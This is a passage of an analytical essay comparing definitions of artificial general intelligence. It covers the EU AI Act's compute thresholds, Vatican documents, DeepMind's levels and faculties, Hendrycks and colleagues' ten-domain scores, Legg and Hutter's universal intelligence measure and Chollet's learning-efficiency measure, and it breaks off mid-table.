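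Both men were explaining why the country should hurry, and a rough idea of the goal might be enough for that. Kuiken called the project a "strategic North Star", which is something to steer by without expecting to reach it. But the commission had asked Congress to fund "acquiring" AGI, which treats it as something the country could actually obtain.

Ball doubts that a race to build a bomb is the right model. He compares AGI to electricity and computers, which armies depend on but which aren't weapons, and asks whether a Manhattan Project for electricity would have made sense. If he is right, a sharper definition of AGI would have exposed the problem with the bomb model sooner. A bomb is one device with one use, but a machine meant to do any mental task wouldn't become a military advantage at a single moment, because it might be useful in logistics long before it could plan a campaign.

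### Generality as a number

The European Union needed a definition to decide which companies must obey its AI Act of 2024. The Act regulates the "general-purpose AI model" rather than AGI by name. Article 3(63) describes this as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build the model into their own products. The definition excludes models still in research or development that aren't yet on the market.

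This definition is based on capability, but it doesn't use humans as the benchmark. The model has to be competent, but it need not be as competent as a typical adult or a professional. The definition requires breadth and hardly any particular level of skill, so a system can meet it while being worse than people at everything it does. Somebody still has to judge what counts as "significant", "competently" and "wide", and a company that judges wrongly may break the law.

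In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published guidelines that replace most of that judgement with two facts about the model. As a general rule, a model counts as general-purpose if:

- its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The second condition is a proxy for the range of tasks a model can do. According to the guidelines, a model that produces language can usually do more kinds of task, because language is a means of communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning. The condition excludes chess programs and weather models, however much computing power went into them.

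Neither fact is the same as generality, and the European Commission doesn't claim otherwise. The rule resembles the alcohol limit for drivers. Some people drive badly below the limit and a few drive well above it, but police can measure alcohol at the roadside and can't measure fitness to drive. Similarly, a company can estimate how much computing power it will use to train a model before training is finished, and an inspector with access to its records can repeat the calculation. Testing for "significant generality" would require an agreed set of tasks and a pass mark, which attempts to define AGI have repeatedly struggled to settle.

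A rough rule is also tolerable because a mistake isn't very expensive. The developer of an ordinary general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, so a company wrongly covered by the rule has some extra paperwork. Under the old agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, a wrong decision about whether AGI had been achieved could have moved billions of dollars.

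The rule can include models that are too narrow and exclude ones that are general. A model built only to transcribe speech might meet both conditions, because it generates text and may have taken a lot of training, yet it does one job. The guidelines use this example and exclude the model. A robot controller might learn to cook, clean and fold laundry, but it would fail the output condition if it produced only movements.

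The computing figure can also separate models that do the same things. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, which is below the figure. The same model trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³, which is above it. The second model will probably be somewhat better, but it would be surprising if only the second were general. As developers find more efficient ways to train models, more models with broad abilities will fall below the figure.

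The European Commission deals with such cases by allowing exceptions. The law does not cover a model that meets both conditions but clearly lacks generality, and it does cover one that fails them but is clearly general. Hard cases therefore still depend on the vague wording of Article 3(63). The guidelines make these cases rare, which is probably as much as a regulator can hope for.

This bar is very low by the standards of AGI. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would qualify because it generates text and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, yet it often lost coherence in long passages and was poor at arithmetic. The AI Act reserves its stricter duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so this test also compares machines with other machines rather than with people. The Act presumes that a model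 has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

California's legislators made similar choices in SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. They defined a "foundation model" partly as one "designed for generality of output", and applied the law's safety duties to developers of such models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. What a developer designed a model to do is easier to establish than the generality it "displays", which is the EU's wording, but it is a weaker guarantee that the model can do anything in particular.

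### The Holy See's two meanings of "intelligence"

Unlike these bodies, the Catholic Church took a position on what intelligence is. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued in January 2025 by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, contains both a capability-based definition of AGI and an argument that capability isn't intelligence.

In paragraph 9, the departments define AGI as a single system that would work in every cognitive domain and could perform "any task within the scope of human intelligence". They attribute this aim to researchers and treat it as hypothetical. They mention superintelligence as a further state that some people think AGI might reach. They therefore separate two standards that the US commissioners put into one sentence, and their definition is a better summary of what researchers mean by AGI.

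In the next three paragraphs, the Vatican departments object to the assumption behind the word "intelligence". They say that human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, while the word has a functional meaning in AI, where people judge a system by whether its responses are suitable, regardless of how it produces them. Their example is Turing's test of conversation. They say that the "behaviour" it examines covers only particular intellectual tasks and leaves out much of human experience, including emotion and moral and religious sensibility. They conclude that AI can perform tasks but can't think.

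To explain what is missing, the departments draw on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reason, which works step by step towards a judgement, from intellect, an inward grasp of the truth. Aquinas saw these as two ways in which one intelligence operates. The departments add that people think as embodied beings, learn with and through others, and want the truth for its own sake. A person's intelligence can show in how an artisan sees the form hidden in a piece of material, or in how a friend knows the right thing to say.

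This account makes the definition in paragraph 9 harder to apply than it looks. If comforting a friend and carving a block of wood are tasks "within the scope of human intelligence", an AGI has to do both, and most definitions limited to desk work are too easy to meet. If they aren't tasks, a machine could meet the definition and still lack much of what the Church means by intelligence. The second reading fits the rest of the note better, and it allows a Catholic to accept that a machine is an AGI while denying that it thinks.

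No test result could refute that denial, because it isn't about results. The position is consistent, whether or not it is philosophically sound, and the departments readily grant that AI can produce text and images that nobody can tell from human work.

Elsewhere they make claims that look more like predictions, such as that AI can't "currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. Suppose experienced priests compared moral advice from a machine with advice from other priests, without knowing which was which, and found the machine's just as good. The departments could reply that giving wise advice isn't the same as discernment, which belongs to a person with a conscience and a history. But then "currently" is the wrong word, since no improvement in the machine's advice would change their answer.

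The departments' contrast between human learning and that of AI "lacking a physical body" is similarly open to doubt, because engineers can put AI into a robot with cameras and touch sensors. The departments would presumably reply that having sensors isn't the same as growing up in a body, with hunger, illness and parents. That may well be true, but then their objection is about the kind of life a machine has rather than its lack of a body.

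### *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*

A second Church text, the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, followed in March 2026. It is mainly about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Catholic Outlook's *Almost a Blasphemy* explains that the commission only advises the pope, who approves its texts for publication but is free to reject its guidance.

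The theologians separate narrow AI from AGI because they think the two raise different questions. With narrow AI, they have practical, immediate worries about who chose the data and what biases are at work when software helps decide who gets a loan or medical care, or which prisoner is likely to reoffend. With AGI, they worry about losing control, and about people asking AI to solve the problems AI has caused until nobody can reverse the process.

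The theologians describe AGI as a future technology that could replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence". The restriction to those aspects is useful because it makes explicit what *Antiqua et Nova* only implies, that the machine would take over one part of human intelligence and another part would remain. They include in the remaining part moral responsibility, openness to God, and knowledge that depends on having a body or is handed down from one generation to the next.

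The rest of the description is much less satisfactory. The International Theological Commission says that AGI would work through extremely high computing speeds, which future quantum processors would make possible. But speed doesn't produce breadth. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and couldn't play draughts. It's also unclear why quantum processors would be necessary, since the systems that people have already called AGI run on conventional chips.

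If the theologians meant this as a forecast, it may turn out to be wrong. It would be a more serious problem as part of the definition, because a machine with all the required abilities would not count as an AGI if it ran on the wrong hardware. Gubrud's requirement about the brain's complexity and speed had the same weakness.

The theologians also seem unsure how near AGI is. Within one paragraph they call the goal "still far off" and then decline to say whether it is a distant dream or an imminent innovation. They don't need to settle this, because they say AGI interests them for making people look harder at what is distinctive about human intelligence, and the prospect of such a machine is enough to do that.

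Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in his own name two months later. His *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights and duties of workers and employers in the industrial age.

### What each definition was for

| Body | Compared with | What the machine must do | What the definition was for |
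|---|---|---|---|
| USCC | the sharpest human minds | surpass them at every task | giving a national programme its goal |
| European Union | no human | a wide range of tasks, usually inferred from computing power and output | deciding which developers have legal duties |
| California | no human | suit many tasks, with very high computing power for the safety duties | deciding which developers have safety duties |
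| Vatican, *Antiqua et Nova* | human intelligence, level not given | any task within its scope | contrasting performance with thought |
| International Theological Commission | the computational side of human intelligence | replace it | asking what else there is to being human |

These bodies couldn't all use the same definition. If the EU adopted the US commissioners' wording, its law would apply to nobody, because no company has a machine that beats the sharpest minds at every task. The commissioners, using the EU's wording, would have asked Congress to fund a race to build something OpenAI had built four years earlier with GPT-3.

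The Church is freer to accept whatever threshold researchers choose, because its claim that performing tasks isn't thinking is equally true or false of a machine that barely passes the EU's test and one that outperforms every human expert. The US commissioners and the EU don't need the Church's distinction either. EU rules, for example, require the same paperwork from a developer whether or not its model thinks.

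## Can a scale or a set of tests make the definition precise?

Researchers who want to know how close a machine is to AGI have to measure its generality, which the EU could avoid because it only had to decide which companies must submit documentation. Two groups have tried to fill in the details that "everything a human can do" leaves out, one with a grading scale and the other with a set of tests borrowed from human psychology.

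### Breadth and performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it;
2. rate breadth and performance separately;
3. count cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but don't require physical ones;
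4. ask whether a system could do a task, not whether anybody has put it to work;
5. test things people value in real life, which psychologists call ecological validity;
6. mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The fourth principle excludes tests like Nadella's, which depend on how widely people use the machine. The second principle produces a grid that classifies each system as narrow or general and by its level of performance.

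| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
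| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

Morris and colleagues think that level 2, "Competent AGI", is closest to what many people have meant by AGI. To reach it, a system has to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a revision in September 2025.

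DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent", while OpenAI's Charter makes high autonomy part of the definition. On the DeepMind scale, a system could be an Expert AGI even if its owners only let it answer questions. That seems right, since a surgeon doesn't become less skilled when the hospital stops her from operating alone.

### Placing ChatGPT on the grid

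In September 2023 the team put ChatGPT at level 1, Emerging AGI. That took at least four judgements.

Someone had to judge whether ChatGPT was general, which was easy because it could discuss law, cooking and computer code. But the grid has only two columns, so a system that can do thirty kinds of work may have to share one with a system that can do three thousand. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality instead.

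For each task, someone also had to choose which adults counted as skilled. For programming, these could be professional programmers or anyone who has taken a course, and the two groups have very different medians.

The team then had to estimate how ChatGPT compared with them, and judged it Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right.

Finally, rating a system requires deciding what "most tasks" means. The team thought ChatGPT was still at the Emerging level on most tasks, but they didn't publish a list of tasks to count. They also suggested two different pass marks. They wrote that a system that passes "the majority" of a future test at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality, but they expected the required share to be "a very high percentage". A system that is Competent at 60 tasks out of 100 would be a Competent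 AGI by the first standard but still Emerging by the second.

Rating narrow systems requires similar judgements. The team rated DALL-E 2 Expert because it draws better than most people. But the Expert level compares a system with skilled adults, and drawing better than most people is much easier than drawing better than nine out of ten illustrators. They kept it below level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users struggle to write instructions that get the best results.

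Newer systems are no easier to place on a percentile scale. The results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra mostly give the share of problems it solved, and turning those scores into percentiles would require testing skilled people on the same problems.

The scale also gives odd results for humans. A typical accountant can't write software, translate Japanese or read an X-ray, so she performs like an unskilled person at most skilled tasks and would be rated Emerging. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual people perform unevenly but are still generally intelligent. Level 2 therefore compares a machine with specialists from many fields, and a machine could fall short of it while being more versatile than any person.

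Five levels still leave the problem of where to draw the lines between them, but they make each dispute less important. Two people who disagree about whether a system is at level 1 or level 2 can still agree that it is general and weak at mathematics, which they couldn't do if the only question were whether AGI had arrived.

### DeepMind's second attempt

The 2023 paper left the tasks for later. In March 2026, a larger DeepMind group that included Morris and Legg returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten "cognitive faculties" that a general system should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

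They propose to test a system on many tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. The tests should be private, so that developers can't train on the answers, and an outside party should check them.

This replaces the 2023 scheme's single level with a profile of ten percentiles. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma), rather than with specialists chosen separately for each task. That is a much lower bar for specialised work. Strengths can no longer make up for weaknesses, because Burnell and colleagues say a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence.

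One of their readings of the profile is too generous. They say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". That is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. By the earlier arithmetic, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would match only about 9 per cent of people in all ten, even with a correlation of 0.5 between faculties. Their claim that a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty can match almost anyone is much more accurate. Such a system would match at least 90 per cent of people in all ten, even if the faculties are unrelated.

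The larger problem is that most of the tests don't exist. The paper shows profiles only for imaginary systems and reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In a post on Google's blog, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Where the ten domains come from

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors had already published scores for real systems in October 2025, in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They base the list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which underlies most intelligence tests that clinicians give.

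The theory comes from correlations between test scores. Psychologists give many people many tests and measure how closely the scores on each pair of tests go together. Suppose they use four tests. Vocabulary and historical facts correlate at 0.7, number series and shape puzzles also correlate at 0.7, and every other pair correlates at 0.3. Psychologists then use a method called factor analysis to look for a few hidden influences that would produce this pattern.

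In this invented case, a simple answer is that 30 per cent of the variation in each score comes from something all four tests share, 40 per cent from something shared only within a pair, and 30 per cent from the individual test. Two tests in the same pair then share 30 + 40 = 70 per cent of their variation, which gives the correlation of 0.7. Tests from different pairs share only the first 30 per cent, which gives 0.3. A psychologist might call the influences shared within each pair "acquired knowledge" and "reasoning about new problems", and the influence common to all four tests "general intelligence", or *g*.

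CHC theory arranges the results of a century of such studies in three layers, with *g* at the top, a set of broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a version of the middle layer by the psychologist Kevin McGrew that has 16 abilities, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, leave out these three because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs.

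The correlations describe how people differ from one another, so factor analysis will miss an ability that everyone shares equally. If every healthy adult knows that a glass bottle will probably break when it hits concrete, everyone gets the same score on a test of that knowledge, and the scores can't correlate with anything. Yet a machine might well lack such an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues do include common sense, using a bottle dropped on concrete as their example, but they give it only 2 points out of 100.

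### Fifty-seven per cent

Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
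| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storage, which means that neither could learn something one day and still know it the next. GPT-5 lost 6 of the 10 points for retrieval, 4 of them for making up facts.

These scores are now old, and the 57 per cent figure describes AI in 2025. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no official score for any later model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects that GPT-5.4 would score above 57, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that lets it work as an agent.

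Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth but admit that other weights could be reasonable. The table below shows the same results scored under some other rules.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 27 | 57 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning count 20% each; the other six domains share 20% | 39 | 79 |
| Working memory, storage, retrieval and speed count 20% each; the other six share 20% | 24 | 37 |
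| Storage and retrieval count as one domain out of nine | 28 | 61 |
| The weakest domain decides | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 looks close to AGI under the second rule but far from it under the third, and if the weakest domain decides the score, OpenAI made no progress between 2023 and 2025. The fourth rule makes less difference, but it is plausible because McGrew's list of 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one. More recent versions of the theory separate them, so the published choice is defensible too. The choice between these two ways of classifying human memory changes GPT-5's total by four points.

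The weights inside the domains are just as debatable. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

A system that scores full marks in every domain gets 100 under all of these rules, so the weights affect only how far a system seems to be from AGI, not whether it counts as AGI. Early thermometers had a similar problem. Alcohol and mercury thermometers marked at the same two fixed points gave different readings in between, because the liquids expand at different rates. Physicists eventually used a theory of heat to decide which readings to trust, but nobody has a theory of intelligence that could be used to judge the score of 57 in the same way.

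So treating the total score as a measure of how close AI is to AGI is risky. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) does this when it suggests that AI is already halfway there. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. The forecast is usefully specific, but a system could score 95 with only half marks for long-term memory storage, and it wouldn't be an AGI by the definition.

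Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They say a system that scored 90 in total but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. That comparison supports judging a system by its weakest domain, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the points.

The human used for comparison also differs slightly from the one in the definition. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered all ten domains, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from having a college degree. Few well-educated adults would get full marks for calculus, musical judgement and reaction time. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including this one, for lacking solid comparisons with human performance. In this test, evaluators decide by hand whether a system can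 do each task, so different evaluators may arrive at different totals.

### Notebooks and memory

A LessWrong writer objects in *a bad definition of agi* that an AGI could score below 100, because a system can use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses. The writer adds that GPT-5's score of zero on the memory test is unsurprising, because the test excludes external tools.

A good objection to defining AGI by capability is that a system can use workarounds for abilities it lacks. A lawyer with a terrible memory may serve her clients perfectly well by writing everything down, and they have no reason to care whether the facts are in her head or her notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their examples are putting a huge amount of text in front of a model so that it needn't remember anything, and letting it search for facts it can't recall reliably.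 They say they want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that humans have. This brings back some of the concern with how a system works, which Morris and colleagues had tried to exclude.

Their best reply is that the workarounds fail. Rereading everything is slow and expensive, and they argue that it breaks down on jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. If so, an examiner could detect the missing ability by setting a job that lasts a month. That job would then be the better test, and a system that passed it with a notebook should get the points.

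Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same tools. They acknowledge that when a system looks up historical dates on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory for history.

### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named after. A bathroom scale measures weight, but it is a poor measure of health, even though the two are related. Construct validity is harder to establish for mental tests, because nobody can observe a trait such as working memory directly and compare it with the score.

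In a common test of working memory, an examiner reads out some digits and the person repeats them in reverse order. People have to hold the digits in mind, and most fail once a few more digits are added. Their scores also indicate how well they do other things, such as following a long and complicated passage. But a language model has the digits in its input the whole time, so the task is closer to copying from a page.

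The published scores include an example of this. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text, 2 points out of 2. Yet in explaining why it lost marks for reading, Hendrycks and colleagues attribute its trouble with long documents to its "imprecise working memory" and the small amount of text it could take in at once. Such trouble would be surprising in a person who got full marks on the working memory test. GPT-4 evidently had it anyway, so that short test can't have measured the ability that long documents need.

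Aguilera Briones points out that no amount of evidence from people can show that a test works for machines. Morris and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers. Stanford University computer scientist Amelia Hardy compares AGI tests with IQ tests in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, and says it is hard to know whether either kind measures what we care about. David Rein of the research organisation METR adds in the same article that a model can pass the bar exam without being able to do an expert's work in messy real conditions.

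Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They define each ability by describing the task rather than by fixing a set of questions, so an evaluator can reword the questions, invent new ones or use a better test when one appears. This is a good defence against a system that has memorised the answers. It helps less with the digits, because a system could copy new digits just as easily.

A better reply is that much of the battery doesn't need construct validity. If a system accurately transcribes speech in many accents and noisy rooms, it can transcribe speech, and nobody has to infer a hidden trait. The objection applies where a short test stands in for something larger, as shape puzzles do for reasoning about anything new. Researchers could validate those tests again on machines by checking whether systems that score well later do well at real work. Burnell and colleagues say this research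 is still needed, and list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their scheme.

Researchers could also repeat the factor analysis with AI systems in place of people. Some have begun to compare abilities across many models, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which these abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. A general factor among AI systems might therefore mostly reflect differences in developers' budgets.

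### A theory in disguise

Both groups want to avoid arguing about what intelligence is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the 2023 DeepMind paper as "purportedly deflationary", meaning that it starts out trying to give people a common language without taking a position on what AGI ought to be. They doubt that it stays neutral. The objection is even stronger against a list of domains, because the claim that intelligence has ten specific parts is itself a theory of intelligence.

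The differences between the two lists of ten show how much theory is involved. Speed and mathematics each make up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind include mathematics under broader faculties and measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Their ten faculties include social cognition, metacognition and attention. None of these is a separate domain in *A Definition of AGI*, which gives 2 points to working out what other people believe and spreads other social skills across several domains. A machine that was fast and good at mathematics but very poor at social tasks would therefore do much better on the tests in *A Definition of AGI* than on DeepMind's.

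Hendrycks and colleagues can answer the charge that they disguise their theory. They name it, call it the best-supported model of human cognition, and refer readers to psychologists who dispute it. They also acknowledge leaving out abilities that other theories include, such as the bodily skill in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. But a theory of how humans differ from one another is still an odd foundation for a claim about machines.

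Burnell and colleagues defend their list as a practical starting point, and they expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines. They also predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If a system with almost no social cognition handled everything from sales to nursing rotas as well as people do, the prediction would be wrong and they would have reason to drop that faculty. Because evidence could refute it in this way, the theory is a reasonable basis for a test. It is also fairly modest, since it concerns which abilities matter for getting things done and not what intelligence is in itself.

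### Settled with reasons and settled by decree

| Open choice | *Levels of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison human | skilled adults, chosen for each task | adults with an upper secondary education | a well-educated adult who has mastered all ten domains |
| Task set | cognitive and metacognitive, no list | ten faculties, many tests missing | ten domains |
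| Performance bar | a percentile on "most" tasks | a percentile in each faculty, no pass mark | 100 points |
| Speed | not settled | measured separately | a tenth of the score |
| Tools | not settled | allowed if built in, and people get the same | no substitute for the ability itself |

The 2023 scale separates, with good reason, breadth from performance and being able to do a job from having been hired to do it. But it leaves the set of tasks open, so two examiners using it could still reach different verdicts on the same system. DeepMind's second attempt adds a fair way to compare machines with people, by giving both the same tests under the same conditions. This would be useful whichever faculties are chosen for testing.

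*A Definition of AGI* stipulates most of the rest. Nothing in psychology requires the comparison human to have finished secondary school, or the ten domains to count equally. Its choice of domains has a stronger basis, because evidence from people supports treating them as separate abilities, but that evidence doesn't show that a general machine needs all ten or that it needs nothing else.

A convention can make a measurement precise. The metre is one, and it works because nearly everyone uses it. AGI has no such shared standard yet, since neither of the two ten-item lists in circulation is in general use. A convention can support a claim such as "this system scores 57 on Hendrycks's tests", which another evaluator can check by repeating the tests. Claiming that "this system is 57 per cent of the way to AGI" would also require showing that the ten domains and their weights are the right ones.

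Neither set of scores is much help in predicting how a system would cope with a task that isn't on the list. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for adaptation, a 1-point test in which it had to work out an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses.

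## Is it better to define general intelligence by learning than by tasks done?

Some researchers would define general intelligence almost entirely by the ability to learn new tasks. This definition doesn't require a list of every job, including jobs that don't exist yet, because what counts is how a system handles an unfamiliar one. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one well-known mathematical version of this idea, and François Chollet, a former Google engineer, proposed another.

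### Every environment at once

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed many experts' definitions into a single one, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their set-up, the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent isn't told its goal and has to work it out from the rewards, as a dog works out which trick earns a biscuit. Almost any game, test or job can be described this way.

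Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning whatever rule it uses to choose its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
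- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ** is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

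Suppose there were only three environments, with invented program lengths much shorter than real ones. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between the buttons. The third is chess.

| | Weight | Chess specialist | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternate the buttons (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
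| Chess (6 bits) | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **Υ** | | **0.05** | **0.33** |

The learner wins easily despite being very bad at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps statistics on which actions have worked, because Deep Blue can't exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess.

This improves on "everything a human can do", which lacks a rule for deciding what belongs in "everything". "Every environment that a computer could simulate" is such a rule, but it gives very little weight to the things people do. Describing a hospital ward would take an enormous program, so running the ward well would add almost nothing to Υ. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether humans would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. A machine could therefore beat us on this measure and still be useless at our jobs, so the measure is a poor definition of AGI,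 even if it defines intelligence well.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection has some merit. Preferring the simpler of two explanations for the same evidence is usually sensible, but it doesn't follow that doing well in a simple world matters more than doing well in a complicated one.

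### Why nobody can compute it

We could handle the infinite number of environments by testing an agent on a sample. K is harder to deal with. To be sure that a 6-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some programs run for ever, and no general method can tell us which ones, so we can't always know whether a shorter description exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the measure into a practical test, and they describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can get closer and closer to the true value without anybody knowing how close they are.

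Legg and Hutter don't think this disqualifies their definition, and compare it to the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, which no finite set of tests can confirm. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a set of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. It is better to keep the strict definition and accept that the tests are imperfect. The same objection applies to any definition of AGI as a fixed list of tasks.

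A more damaging problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the program. Suppose chess is built into the machine, so that a single bit calls it up, while the two button games take 5 and 6 bits. The chess specialist now scores 0.50 and the learner 0.09, though both perform as before.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, shows that the agent with the highest possible score on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another, and that any computable agent, however stupid, can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine.

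Allowing only simple machines doesn't solve this, because a machine is simple only relative to some other machine, and, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, that other machine must also be chosen. The same thesis explains that the choice matters much less for prediction, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer even after a wrong guess, while an agent with bad assumptions may never try the action that would correct them.

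The worst machines are contrived, like the one-task weightings in *The Relativity of AGI*, and nobody would seriously choose a language in which chess is the shortest program. But Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's judgement of which tasks matter, and deciding which languages are reasonable requires some of that judgement.

### Two learners with the same skill

Chollet objects to measuring performance at all unless we also ask where it came from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a known task, by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. A system's intelligence, on his definition, is how efficiently it turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Schematically, each task contributes:

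skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the useful information the system has before it starts learning the task. *Experience* is the useful new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when the simplest behaviour that worked in training isn't good enough for later situations. Chollet multiplies each result by the value we place on the task and averages over a chosen "scope" of tasks.

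Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and end up equally good at it. One needs 10 practice games and the other needs 100, because it has to see everything about ten times before learning it. Chollet counts the repeated information as experience for the slower program, because that program hadn't yet absorbed it. The third program in the table came with an almost complete strategy built in. The figures are invented.

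| | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
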